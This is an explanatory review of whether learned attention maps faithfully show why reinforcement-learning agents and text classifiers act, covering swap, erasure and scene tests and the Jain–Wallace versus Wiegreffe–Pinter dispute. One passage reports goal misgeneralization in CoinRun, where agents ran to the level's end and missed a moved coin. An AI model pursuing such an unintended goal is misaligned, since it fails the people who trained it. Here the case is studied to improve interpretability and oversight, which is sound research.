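# Do learned attention weights in reinforcement learning agents faithfully reveal why they act?

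## Attention weights and what it takes to explain an action

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that gives each part of the input a weight between 0 and 1 and passes on a weighted sum of the parts. Language models depend on attention, and researchers have also built it into agents that play video games or chess and into software that controls robot arms. The weights are easy to extract and to draw over a game screen as a heat map, called an attention map, which is bright where the weights are high and dark where they are close to zero. People often read the bright patches as the reason for the agent's next action. The question is whether the learned weights faithfully reveal why the agent acted.

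In the arcade game Space Invaders, the player slides a ship along the bottom of the screen and dodges fire from above. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott et al., 2019) describes a DeepMind agent whose attention map for this game had a bright spot on either side of the ship. Mott and colleagues called these spots "trip wires" because when a bullet crossed the one on the right, the ship moved left. The agent may well have moved because of the bullet, but the evidence so far is only a picture and the action that followed it. Mott and colleagues caution that the maps may not give a complete account of the decision.

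### Agents, policies and value estimates

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the current frame of a game, and selects an action. The environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, a number such as the points just scored. The reward may arrive only after many actions, so the training algorithm has to attribute it to much earlier actions (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*).

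The policy is the learned function that turns what the agent observes into an action or into probabilities of actions. Many agents also produce a value estimate, a prediction of the total reward still to come. One network often computes both, which makes an attention heat map harder to interpret. Mott and colleagues found attention on the displayed score in many Atari games and connected it with the value estimate. A bright patch over the score may therefore have little to do with why the agent moves left or right.

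### How attention computes its output

Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) describe the general computation in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*. The network first turns its input into a set of feature vectors, perhaps one for each word of a text or region of an image. It multiplies each feature vector by two learned matrices to get a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each location $i$. This value is unrelated to the value estimate. Another vector, the query $q$, represents the information needed at the current step. In a game-playing agent, the query can come from the agent's memory of the game so far.

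The mechanism then compares the query with every key to get a score, commonly by taking their dot product:

$$e_i = q \cdot k_i$$

Scores can be any size, so a function called softmax converts them into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

Finally the mechanism multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results:

$$c = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The rest of the network receives $c$. An attention map is a drawing of the $a_i$, and it leaves out the $v_i$ altogether.

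A small example shows how much that omission can matter. Three screen locations, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each value is a single number instead of a vector.

| Location | Score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 5 | 0.450 |

The output is 0.541, and C supplies about 83% of it, yet C would be nearly black on the heat map. Brauwers and Frasincar give the usual interpretation, that each weight directly indicates how important its feature vector is. That holds when the values are of similar size, but the heat map doesn't show whether they are.

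Trained networks can put large attention weights on inputs that contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, examined BERT, a language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each (heads are attention mechanisms that run in parallel, each with its own weights). Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages of text, and that changing those weights did not affect its word predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through the model and measured the length of each vector after multiplying it by its weight, rather than looking at the weight alone. By this measure, the separators contributed little. Larger weights on separators tended to multiply shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length.

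For ordinary words the same correlation was −0.06, so the cancelling occurs mostly with special markers and punctuation. A sensible interpretation is that it lets a head effectively switch off. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be zero, but putting a large weight on a very short vector has nearly the same effect. Mathematically, the same could happen in a game-playing agent, where the patch with the most attention might contribute little to the head's output.

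Weights also have no sign. If the value at C had been −5, its contribution would have been −0.450, but the attention map would have looked the same. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) requires an explanation to be right about the direction in which an input pushed the output, separately from how much the input mattered. A bright patch over an enemy ship could mean that the ship made "move left" more likely or less likely.

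A location on the attention map may represent more than what appears there on the screen. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, discuss text classifiers in which a recurrent network processes the whole sentence before attention is applied. The vector at each position then depends on every other word, so its weight applies to the word in context rather than the word alone. Similarly, in the DeepMind agent, convolutional layers and a layer with memory process the screen first, so a bright cell beside the ship may carry information from neighbouring cells or earlier frames.

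Dark regions are somewhat easier to interpret. If the weighted sum is the only route from the screen to the policy, a location with a weight very close to zero adds almost nothing through that head unless its value is very large. But information from that location may still reach the policy through a neighbouring cell.

### Attention maps and saliency maps

An attention map shows numbers that the network used in its computation. A saliency map looks similar, but researchers compute it separately, either from gradients or by altering the input and measuring how the output changes.

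Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this with blurring. They blurred a small patch of a game frame, ran the agent on the altered frame and recorded how far its output moved, and they repeated this across the screen in steps of five pixels. For the policy, the saliency of a patch is

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

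where $I$ is the original sequence of frames, $I'$ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame, and $\pi_u$ stands for the raw scores from which the agent computes its action probabilities. A second map does the same for the value estimate. The method needs no attention mechanism in the agent at all.

A saliency map led Greydanus and colleagues to revise their explanation of how their Pong agent won. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching the games, they first thought the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But as the ball approached, the map was bright around the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting a fully predictable opponent with a precise series of moves.

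Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, see no compelling reason to use attention weights to find out which inputs mattered to an output. Saliency methods typically cover the entire path from input to output, while an attention weight describes one point along it. This seems right, but saliency maps also have problems, some of which Bastings and Filippova list. Blurring or deleting part of an input may make it unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because something important is missing. Mott and colleagues add that saliency maps cannot reveal decisions that depend on the absence of an object. So if an attention map and a saliency map differ, that alone does not show which is wrong.

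Learned attention weights and saliency maps are easy to confuse in the literature. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 32 works that explain agents' actions with heat maps. Fifteen use attention mechanisms, ten perturb the input and seven use gradients, but Saulières notes that all of these maps may be called "attention maps". *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency maps, despite its title.

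### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which people tend to confuse. A plausible explanation looks convincing to a person, while a faithful explanation correctly describes what the model's output depended on. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's actual reasoning.

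Nobody can establish that a heat map is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the heat map. Showing that people work better with the explanation than without it does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights, because sensible-looking ones would coincide with correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached any answer.

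They are equally wary of the claim, often made about attention, that some models are interpretable by design. They treat it as a hypothesis that must pass the same tests as any explanation computed afterwards.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. For the Space Invaders agent, researchers would ask how often the bright spots match what made the agent move the ship, and in which situations they do not. An attention map that was reliable only when bullets were near would still be useful, provided its users knew that.

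### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose again that the ship moves left. We could explain the move by an input it depended on, such as a bullet on the right. We could also explain it by what the network computed, for example that it computed from several frames where the bullet would land. Or we could explain it by a goal the behaviour serves, such as staying alive to earn more points. All three explanations could be true at once, but evidence for one is usually weak evidence for the others.

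Dazeley and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an account of how the input affected the output a zero-order explanation, and they place the agent's current goal one level higher. They also stress that an agent's actions, unlike an image classifier's separate predictions, form a sequence in which each action helps bring about the next situation. A description of a single frame will therefore miss what the agent is doing over many frames.

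An attention map could at best directly answer only the question about inputs. *STAR* (2026) provides evidence from robotics that what a network computes can change with little visible change in its attention maps. The paper studies vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take images and an instruction and output movements. Its method alters the model's hidden states, the intermediate vectors inside the network, while the model runs. With the same input, the attention maps at three late layers looked much alike with and without the alteration, and the share of image attention that fell on the task object was also similar.

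An agent's goals are even harder to read from a heat map. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to reach a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran competently to the end of the level and missed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same outcome, and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find it wherever it was. An attention map from the original training levels that highlighted the coin would have fitted both "get the coin" and "get to the end", because the coin was always at the end.

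Researchers can test whether an explanation conveys an agent's goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes a test in which researchers train several agents in the same environment, each with a different reward, then show people a situation and an explanation and ask them to identify the agent's goal. Because the researchers chose the rewards, they can check people's answers against the correct one.

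### Swap, erasure and scene tests

Researchers still disagree about how much to trust attention maps, though fewer now accept them without question. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) calls attention weights a natural first layer of attribution but says they are not reliable explanations on their own. To find out more, researchers need to intervene by changing something and observing the effect on the output.

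A swap test replaces the attention weights with different ones and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the output depended on the weights. If it does not, several attention maps are compatible with the same output, so the original map is not the only possible account of it. The result depends on which weights are swapped. In the example above, exchanging the weights of A and B moves the brightest patch but leaves the output at 0.541, because A and B both have the value 0.1. Exchanging the weights of A and C raises the output to 3.36. The test became well known through a dispute over text classifiers between Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

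An erasure test removes an input, or sets its attention weight to zero, and measures the change in output. If erasing the heavily weighted parts changes the output most, that supports reading the weights as a ranking of importance. If erasing the lightly weighted parts changes it more, the ranking is misleading. The result can depend on whether the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, setting A's weight to zero lowers the output from 0.541 to 0.475, while doing the same to C lowers it to 0.091, so the attention map appears to fail. With rescaling, erasing C gives 0.100 and erasing A gives 1.42, because much of A's weight goes to C, which makes A the most influential location. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures only what A added to the sum, while the second also includes how much A's large weight was limiting C's contribution.

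A scene test changes an object or fact in the environment and checks whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The test follows a proposal by Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They argue for changing the game's state and letting the game draw the new frame, so that the agent receives a frame the game could really produce. They also want the claim stated beforehand, including the objects it concerns and the behaviour it predicts. For the Space Invaders agent, a tester could put a bullet on the right, on the left and nowhere, keep everything else the same, and record which way the ship goes. If the ship moves away from the bullet each time and stays put without one, the explanation has passed a fair test. If the ship moves left regardless, the explanation is wrong for that scene, however well the heat map seemed to support it. A pass is evidence about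 the bullet's effect on the ship, but only indirect evidence about the map, since a viewer might have guessed the same explanation from watching the game without the map.

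## Text classifiers with swapped attention

Jain and Wallace ran their swap tests on text classifiers they had trained. Some classified film reviews as positive or negative, newsgroup posts as being about baseball or hockey, or hospital discharge summaries by whether the patient had diabetes. Others answered questions about a passage or predicted whether one sentence followed from another.

Jain and Wallace's main classifier used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. At each word it produces a vector, the hidden state, which can carry information from anywhere in the text. A final layer makes the prediction from the attention-weighted sum of these hidden states. For comparison, they also trained a much simpler "averaging" encoder, in which the vector at each word depends only on that word.

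They reasoned that if attention weights explained the predictions, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

### Attention compared with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in the word would change the prediction if the attention weights stayed fixed. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the prediction when the word is removed. They ranked the words of each text by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

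On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out importance was 0.30. On 20 Newsgroups, the task with baseball and hockey posts, attention had a τ of only about 0.1 with either measure. With the averaging encoder, τ between attention and gradients was much higher, at about 0.65 on both tasks. Both encoders processed the same texts, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the recurrent encoder rather than from attention itself.

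Kendall's τ may make attention look worse than it is, because it counts every pair of words equally. A typical IMDB review in the dataset has 179 words, most of them unimportant, and the ranking of those unimportant words is largely noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out importance generally correlated much more strongly with each other than with attention, although the same noise should have affected both measures.

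The choice of statistic makes a large difference, though. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the largest weights. For ordinary recurrent classifiers, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. The models differed somewhat from Jain and Wallace's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But an attention map could rank 179 words badly and still pick out the top few well, which is what most people want from it.

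### Shuffled and adversarial weights

For the swap test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They measured the change by total variation distance (TVD), which for a classifier with two possible answers is the change in the predicted probability. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention.

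Discharge summaries from patients with diabetes were an exception. When the classifier had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed its prediction greatly. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of the disease, so the predicted probability falls sharply if attention moves away from them.

They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while leaving the prediction nearly the same. In simplified form, the search looks for the weights $\tilde a$ that solve

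$$\max_{\tilde a}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde a, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde a), \hat y(a)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $a$ is the original set of weights and $\hat y$ is the prediction. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. Jain and Wallace set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. In every dataset they found many texts for which very different weights gave almost the same prediction.

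Their best-known example is a film review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier scored it 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the attention map highlighted "waste", which seems to explain the score well. However, the search found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead and still produced an output of 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006, and τ between the original weights and the gradients was 0.29. Jain and Wallace conclude that it is misleading to explain the prediction by pointing to the highlighted word.

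The example doesn't show that "waste" was unimportant, because only the attention weights changed. The word stayed in the review, where it could still affect every hidden state.

### Why a swap can leave the output unchanged

Suppose a text has three locations, and the recurrent encoder has spread information so evenly that all three carry the value 0.5. With attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the output is

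$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

Reversing the weights gives

$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

Any other weights would give 0.5 too, because they always add up to 1. The attention map could be bright anywhere.

Now suppose the first word is "waste", and without it the encoder would have produced 0.9 at all three locations. Deleting the word raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, so the word matters a lot. But no swap of the weights can reveal this, because the word has already influenced every location before attention is applied.

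*Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020) gives a milder example, in which the vector at "movie" might be only 80% "movie", with the other 20% coming from "the" and "good". A heat map that highlights "movie" would then attribute some of the effect of "good" to "movie".

Real hidden states aren't identical, but they can be surprisingly alike. Mohankumar and colleagues measured this by averaging the cosine between each hidden state $h_i$ and the mean of all $n$ hidden states $\bar h$, a quantity known as conicity:

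$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

On IMDB the average was 0.69, against 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. Across all their tasks it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77.

Mohankumar and colleagues then trained classifiers with a penalty for similar hidden states. On IMDB this lowered conicity to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the predictions substantially. On Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. This is good evidence for the explanation, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect changed with it. It also suggests that developers could train models whose attention is easier to interpret, with little loss of accuracy.

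The effect of changing attention weights also depends on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the weights of trained models. Accuracy fell by an average of about 4 percentage points for classifiers that read a single text. It fell by 41 points, from 75.7%, for a model that judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 68 points, from 96.1%, for one that answered simple questions about a short story.

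Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to what the weights depend on. In a single-text classifier, each word's score comes from its own hidden state, so attention acts much like a gate that turns some positions up and others down. In a question-answering model, the score also depends on the question, and the model has to use attention to find the relevant part of the passage. A game-playing agent whose query comes from its memory seems closer to the question-answering model. Swapping its weights may therefore well matter more than in a film-review classifier, but this would have to be tested on the agent itself.

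Even when a model's output depends heavily on its attention weights, the weights may be a poor ranking of which words matter most. In Jain and Wallace's question-answering models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention weights and gradient-based importance scores was between 0.17 and 0.30.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out importance but thought the swaps proved much less than Jain and Wallace believed. They reproduced the recurrent classifiers and ran four tests of their own.

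They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. They trained the same network with uniform weights, giving every word equal attention, and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a task with business and world news. It fell further on diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped both news tasks from the remaining tests, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The small drop on 20 Newsgroups weakens one of Jain and Wallace's most striking results, the τ of about 0.1, which came from that task.

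The same check is useful for newer models. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes replacing attention heads in language models with programs meant to reproduce their behaviour. In GPT-2, replacing up to about half the heads with programs gave nearly the same performance as removing them. Within that range, good performance is weak evidence that the programs are correct.

Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight classifiers for each task that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters. They wanted a baseline for how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so that they could judge whether a different set of weights was unusual. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review sentences, the eight classifiers produced similar weights. On discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights varied widely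 between seeds. That makes Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights for those summaries less surprising, but if a new seed changes which words get the most attention without changing the predictions, a user has little reason to trust the weights from the first run. Wiegreffe and Pinter seem to accept this, since their conference slides list resistance to such variation among the conditions for a faithful explanation.

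In their remaining tests, they reused the learned weights in a simpler model and trained a new model to have different attention. The simpler model processes each word without access to its neighbours, then combines the results using weights supplied from outside. If the recurrent classifier's weights fall on informative words, they should help this model too.

For the new recurrent model, or trained adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the loss

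$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y', \hat y) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(a' \,\|\, a)$$

where $\hat y'$ and $a'$ are the new model's prediction and attention weights, $\hat y$ and $a$ are those of the original model, and KL is another measure of how different two sets of weights are. Training therefore rewards the model for copying the original predictions while attending elsewhere. A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. The table gives F1 scores, with $\lambda$ = 0.001 for the trained adversary.

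| Model and source of its attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned normally | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent, trained adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
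| Word by word, from the normal recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The normal recurrent model's weights helped the simpler model on all four tasks, even more than weights the simpler model learned itself, so they can't be arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful except on the anemia task, where most examples belong to one class and the adversary's attention had moved least.

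Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversary's weights are not an equally good alternative. But the test measures whether the weights fall on words that would help another model, which is different from faithfulness because a model can itself depend on unhelpful words. The recurrent model had also read the whole text when it produced the weights, so the simpler model may have benefited from some of that processing.

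The adversaries' results give considerable support to Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, the adversary in the table scored as well as the normal model, although its weights differed from the original ones by a JSD of 0.615. With a larger $\lambda$, the JSD reached 0.691, close to the maximum, while F1 fell only to 0.888. Attention was harder to change on the diabetes task. The adversary reached a JSD of 0.409 without a lower score, but at 0.646 it scored below uniform attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that most of these results suggest attention is easy to manipulate, though less easy than it seemed when Jain and Wallace altered the weights for each text separately.

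*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) helps explain how a model can attend to different words and still predict well. The study estimated how much information the hidden states carried about the model's output. It grouped the hidden states by attention rank, so its results describe whole datasets rather than single texts. For BiLSTM classifiers with the same kind of attention, the rankings by attention and by information matched closely, with an average τ of 0.92. In adversarially trained models, the average τ was at most 0.09 lower.

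So attention may be a fairly good guide to which hidden states are informative but a bad guide to which words are. The hidden state over a word with little meaning of its own, such as "was", can be informative because the encoder has carried information there from elsewhere in the text. Wen and colleagues note that their analysis does not connect the hidden states back to the input. They also found a much weaker match, averaging 0.45 across encoders, for dot-product attention.

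### Must an explanation be the only one possible?

Jain and Wallace's conclusion depends on the premise that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, none of them can be *the* explanation of it. They say that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the negative verdict. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that finding another does not make the original false. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites this defence to support using attention weights over the sentences of a legal case as explanations, and also checks whether the predictions change when the most heavily weighted sentences are removed.

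The reply is convincing for some texts. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", and either would be enough for a negative verdict, highlighting only one gives a true but incomplete explanation. In such cases, Jain and Wallace think an explanation should include every sufficient reason, but they accept that others may be content with one.

The review with "waste" and "was" is harder to defend in this way, because the word "was" is no reason to call a review negative. The altered weights probably worked because the hidden state at "was" already encoded the review's negative sentiment. If so, the swap showed that where the attention fell was a poor guide to where the information had come from, and did not uncover a second reason in the text.

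The answer also depends on what kind of explanation people want. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a plausible explanation need not be unique, and that neither paper's results undermine using attention for plausible explanations. But they also say that Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense for anyone who wants to understand how a model's inputs lead to its outputs. This is a large concession for oversight, because someone checking whether an agent is safe wants that understanding.

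Jain and Wallace's milder premise, that attention should agree with other measures of importance, has turned out to be less certain than either side thought. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the dispute and describes a study in which Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods. The methods agreed with one another only slightly. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should not judge an explanation by whether it matches other methods. If they are right, Jain and Wallace's low correlations are weaker evidence against attention than they seemed.

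### Are altered weights a real alternative?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to altering the weights for one text at a time while the rest of the model stays fixed. The attention mechanism learned together with the other layers and computes its weights from the text. Jain and Wallace replaced these computed weights with numbers that the trained model might never produce. An average IMDB review also has 179 weights feeding into a single prediction, so it would be strange if no other combination gave the same result. According to Bibal and colleagues, Ju and colleagues go further and argue that the manipulation is meaningless because a network with manipulated weights no longer counts as a trained model.

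Jain and Wallace admit that the model's own attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. Whether this matters depends on the claim. To test a claim that a prediction depended on attention being on "waste", it is reasonable to move the attention and see whether the prediction changes, just as an engineer can disconnect a part to find out whether a machine needs it. The altered weights don't have to be ones the model would produce. Random shuffling is the more convincing test here because the shuffles aren't selected for their result, while the adversarial search keeps only weights that leave the prediction unchanged.

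Altering attention one text at a time is not enough to show that a model could have learned to make the same predictions with a different attention map. That requires a complete alternative model that computes its own weights for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter were right to insist on this, and they often succeeded in training such models. Bibal and colleagues also report that researchers have trained models to give little attention weight to words that the models rely on.

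Theory has not settled the matter. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

### Later tests on language models

The 2019 experiments helped move researchers from just looking at attention maps to intervening on attention heads, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Results from a recurrent classifier with one attention layer may not carry over to transformers, the networks behind current language models, because transformers have many heads in many layers.

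Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested a milder intervention than swapping attention. In four small language models, they added a constant to the pre-softmax attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer. The strongest setting raised the average attention on these tokens by 16–24%. The intervention had no measurable effect on the performance of GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, but the larger LLaMA model seemed to get slightly worse. In the fourth model, OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

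Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words contribute through what their hidden states contain rather than how much attention they receive. This fits the earlier results on recurrent classifiers, but the evidence is limited. Dangal and Shakya tested the LLaMA models with only two random seeds. They measured performance at distances of 40 to 90 tokens but confirmed the increase in attention only for words five tokens away. The increase was also small in absolute terms, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B. A model whose output doesn't respond to such a small change might still respond to a full shuffle of its attention weights.

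## Text classifiers with attention erased

People usually read an attention map as a ranking, in which the brightest word matters most. An erasure test checks that ranking directly, while a swap test does not. Serrano and Smith ran the best-known erasure tests in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), independently of Jain and Wallace and at about the same time.

They set a deliberately low standard by asking only whether hidden states with larger weights matter more to the output, not whether the words themselves do.

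Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The main model was hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. Serrano and Smith erased weights only in the final attention layer, so in this model they were erasing the weights on sentences. They also tested "flat" models with a single attention layer over all the words.

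### Erasing one weight

For each text, Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and recorded the change in the output. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened during training.

Erasing the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were almost equal. However, the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. The table shows the percentage of test texts for which each erasure changed the hierarchical recurrent model's prediction.

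| Dataset | Only the highest weight changed it | Both changed it | Neither changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

In only about 1–3% of texts, erasing the random weight changed the prediction when erasing the highest weight did not, so the highest weight was clearly the better guess at which weight mattered. But in most texts neither erasure changed the prediction, which surprised Serrano and Smith because the model typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

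Redundancy probably explains part of this result. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and any one of them could be enough to classify it. The sentence with the most attention may then have contributed as the attention map indicates, so an unchanged prediction doesn't prove the map wrong.

The arithmetic suggests another explanation. Erasing location $i$ and rescaling the other weights changes the weighted sum $c$ by

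$$\Delta c = \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(c - v_i)$$

The effect of erasing a location depends on its weight $a_i$ and on how far its value $v_i$ is from the weighted average $c$. If $v_i$ equals $c$, erasing the location does nothing, however large its weight. Mohankumar and colleagues found that hidden states in recurrent classifiers are often very similar, so we should expect many erasures to have little effect.

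### Erasing weights until the prediction changes

Serrano and Smith dealt with redundancy by erasing attention weights one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the prediction changed. With a good ranking, few erasures should be enough. They ranked the weights in four ways: by size, at random, by gradient, and by gradient multiplied by weight. The gradient measures how much a slight increase in an attention weight would raise the probability of the predicted class.

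Ranking words by attention often did better than chance, but ranking them by gradient usually did better than attention. In ten of the sixteen models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often improved the ranking slightly.

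Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large share of the flat recurrent models' attention weights before the prediction changed, whichever ranking they used. Those models usually attended to hundreds of words, and they point out that even a correct explanation would be of little use if a person had to consider that many at once.

Attention did relatively well at picking out a single location. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the highest attention weight changed more predictions than erasing the weight with the highest gradient. The gradient's advantage therefore came mainly from texts that needed several erasures. This suggests that the brightest spot on an attention map is more reliable than the order of everything below it.

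Attention was also easiest to interpret in models that mixed the least context into each word. Flat models with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its close neighbours, changed their predictions after far fewer erasures than recurrent ones. Models without any encoder needed even fewer, and their attention ranked words about as well as the gradient did, or better. But removing the encoder from the hierarchical model lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 73.1% on Yahoo Answers and from 56.9% to 51.2% on Amazon.

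Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They tested only classifiers and warn that counting changed predictions would be too crude a measure for a language model, where almost any alteration might change the predicted next word.

### What the weight leaves out

The gradient may have done better because it takes account of the value vectors, which an attention map omits. The measure that Kobayashi and colleagues applied to BERT's separators, the length of the weighted vector, corrects part of this omission. In symbols, it is

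$$\lVert a_i f(x_i) \rVert$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. A head's output is the sum of these weighted vectors, so their length is a better measure of what each location adds than the weight alone.

In BERT, the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, but between rarity and attention weight it was only 0.06. BERT thus reduced the contribution of common words mostly by giving them shorter vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

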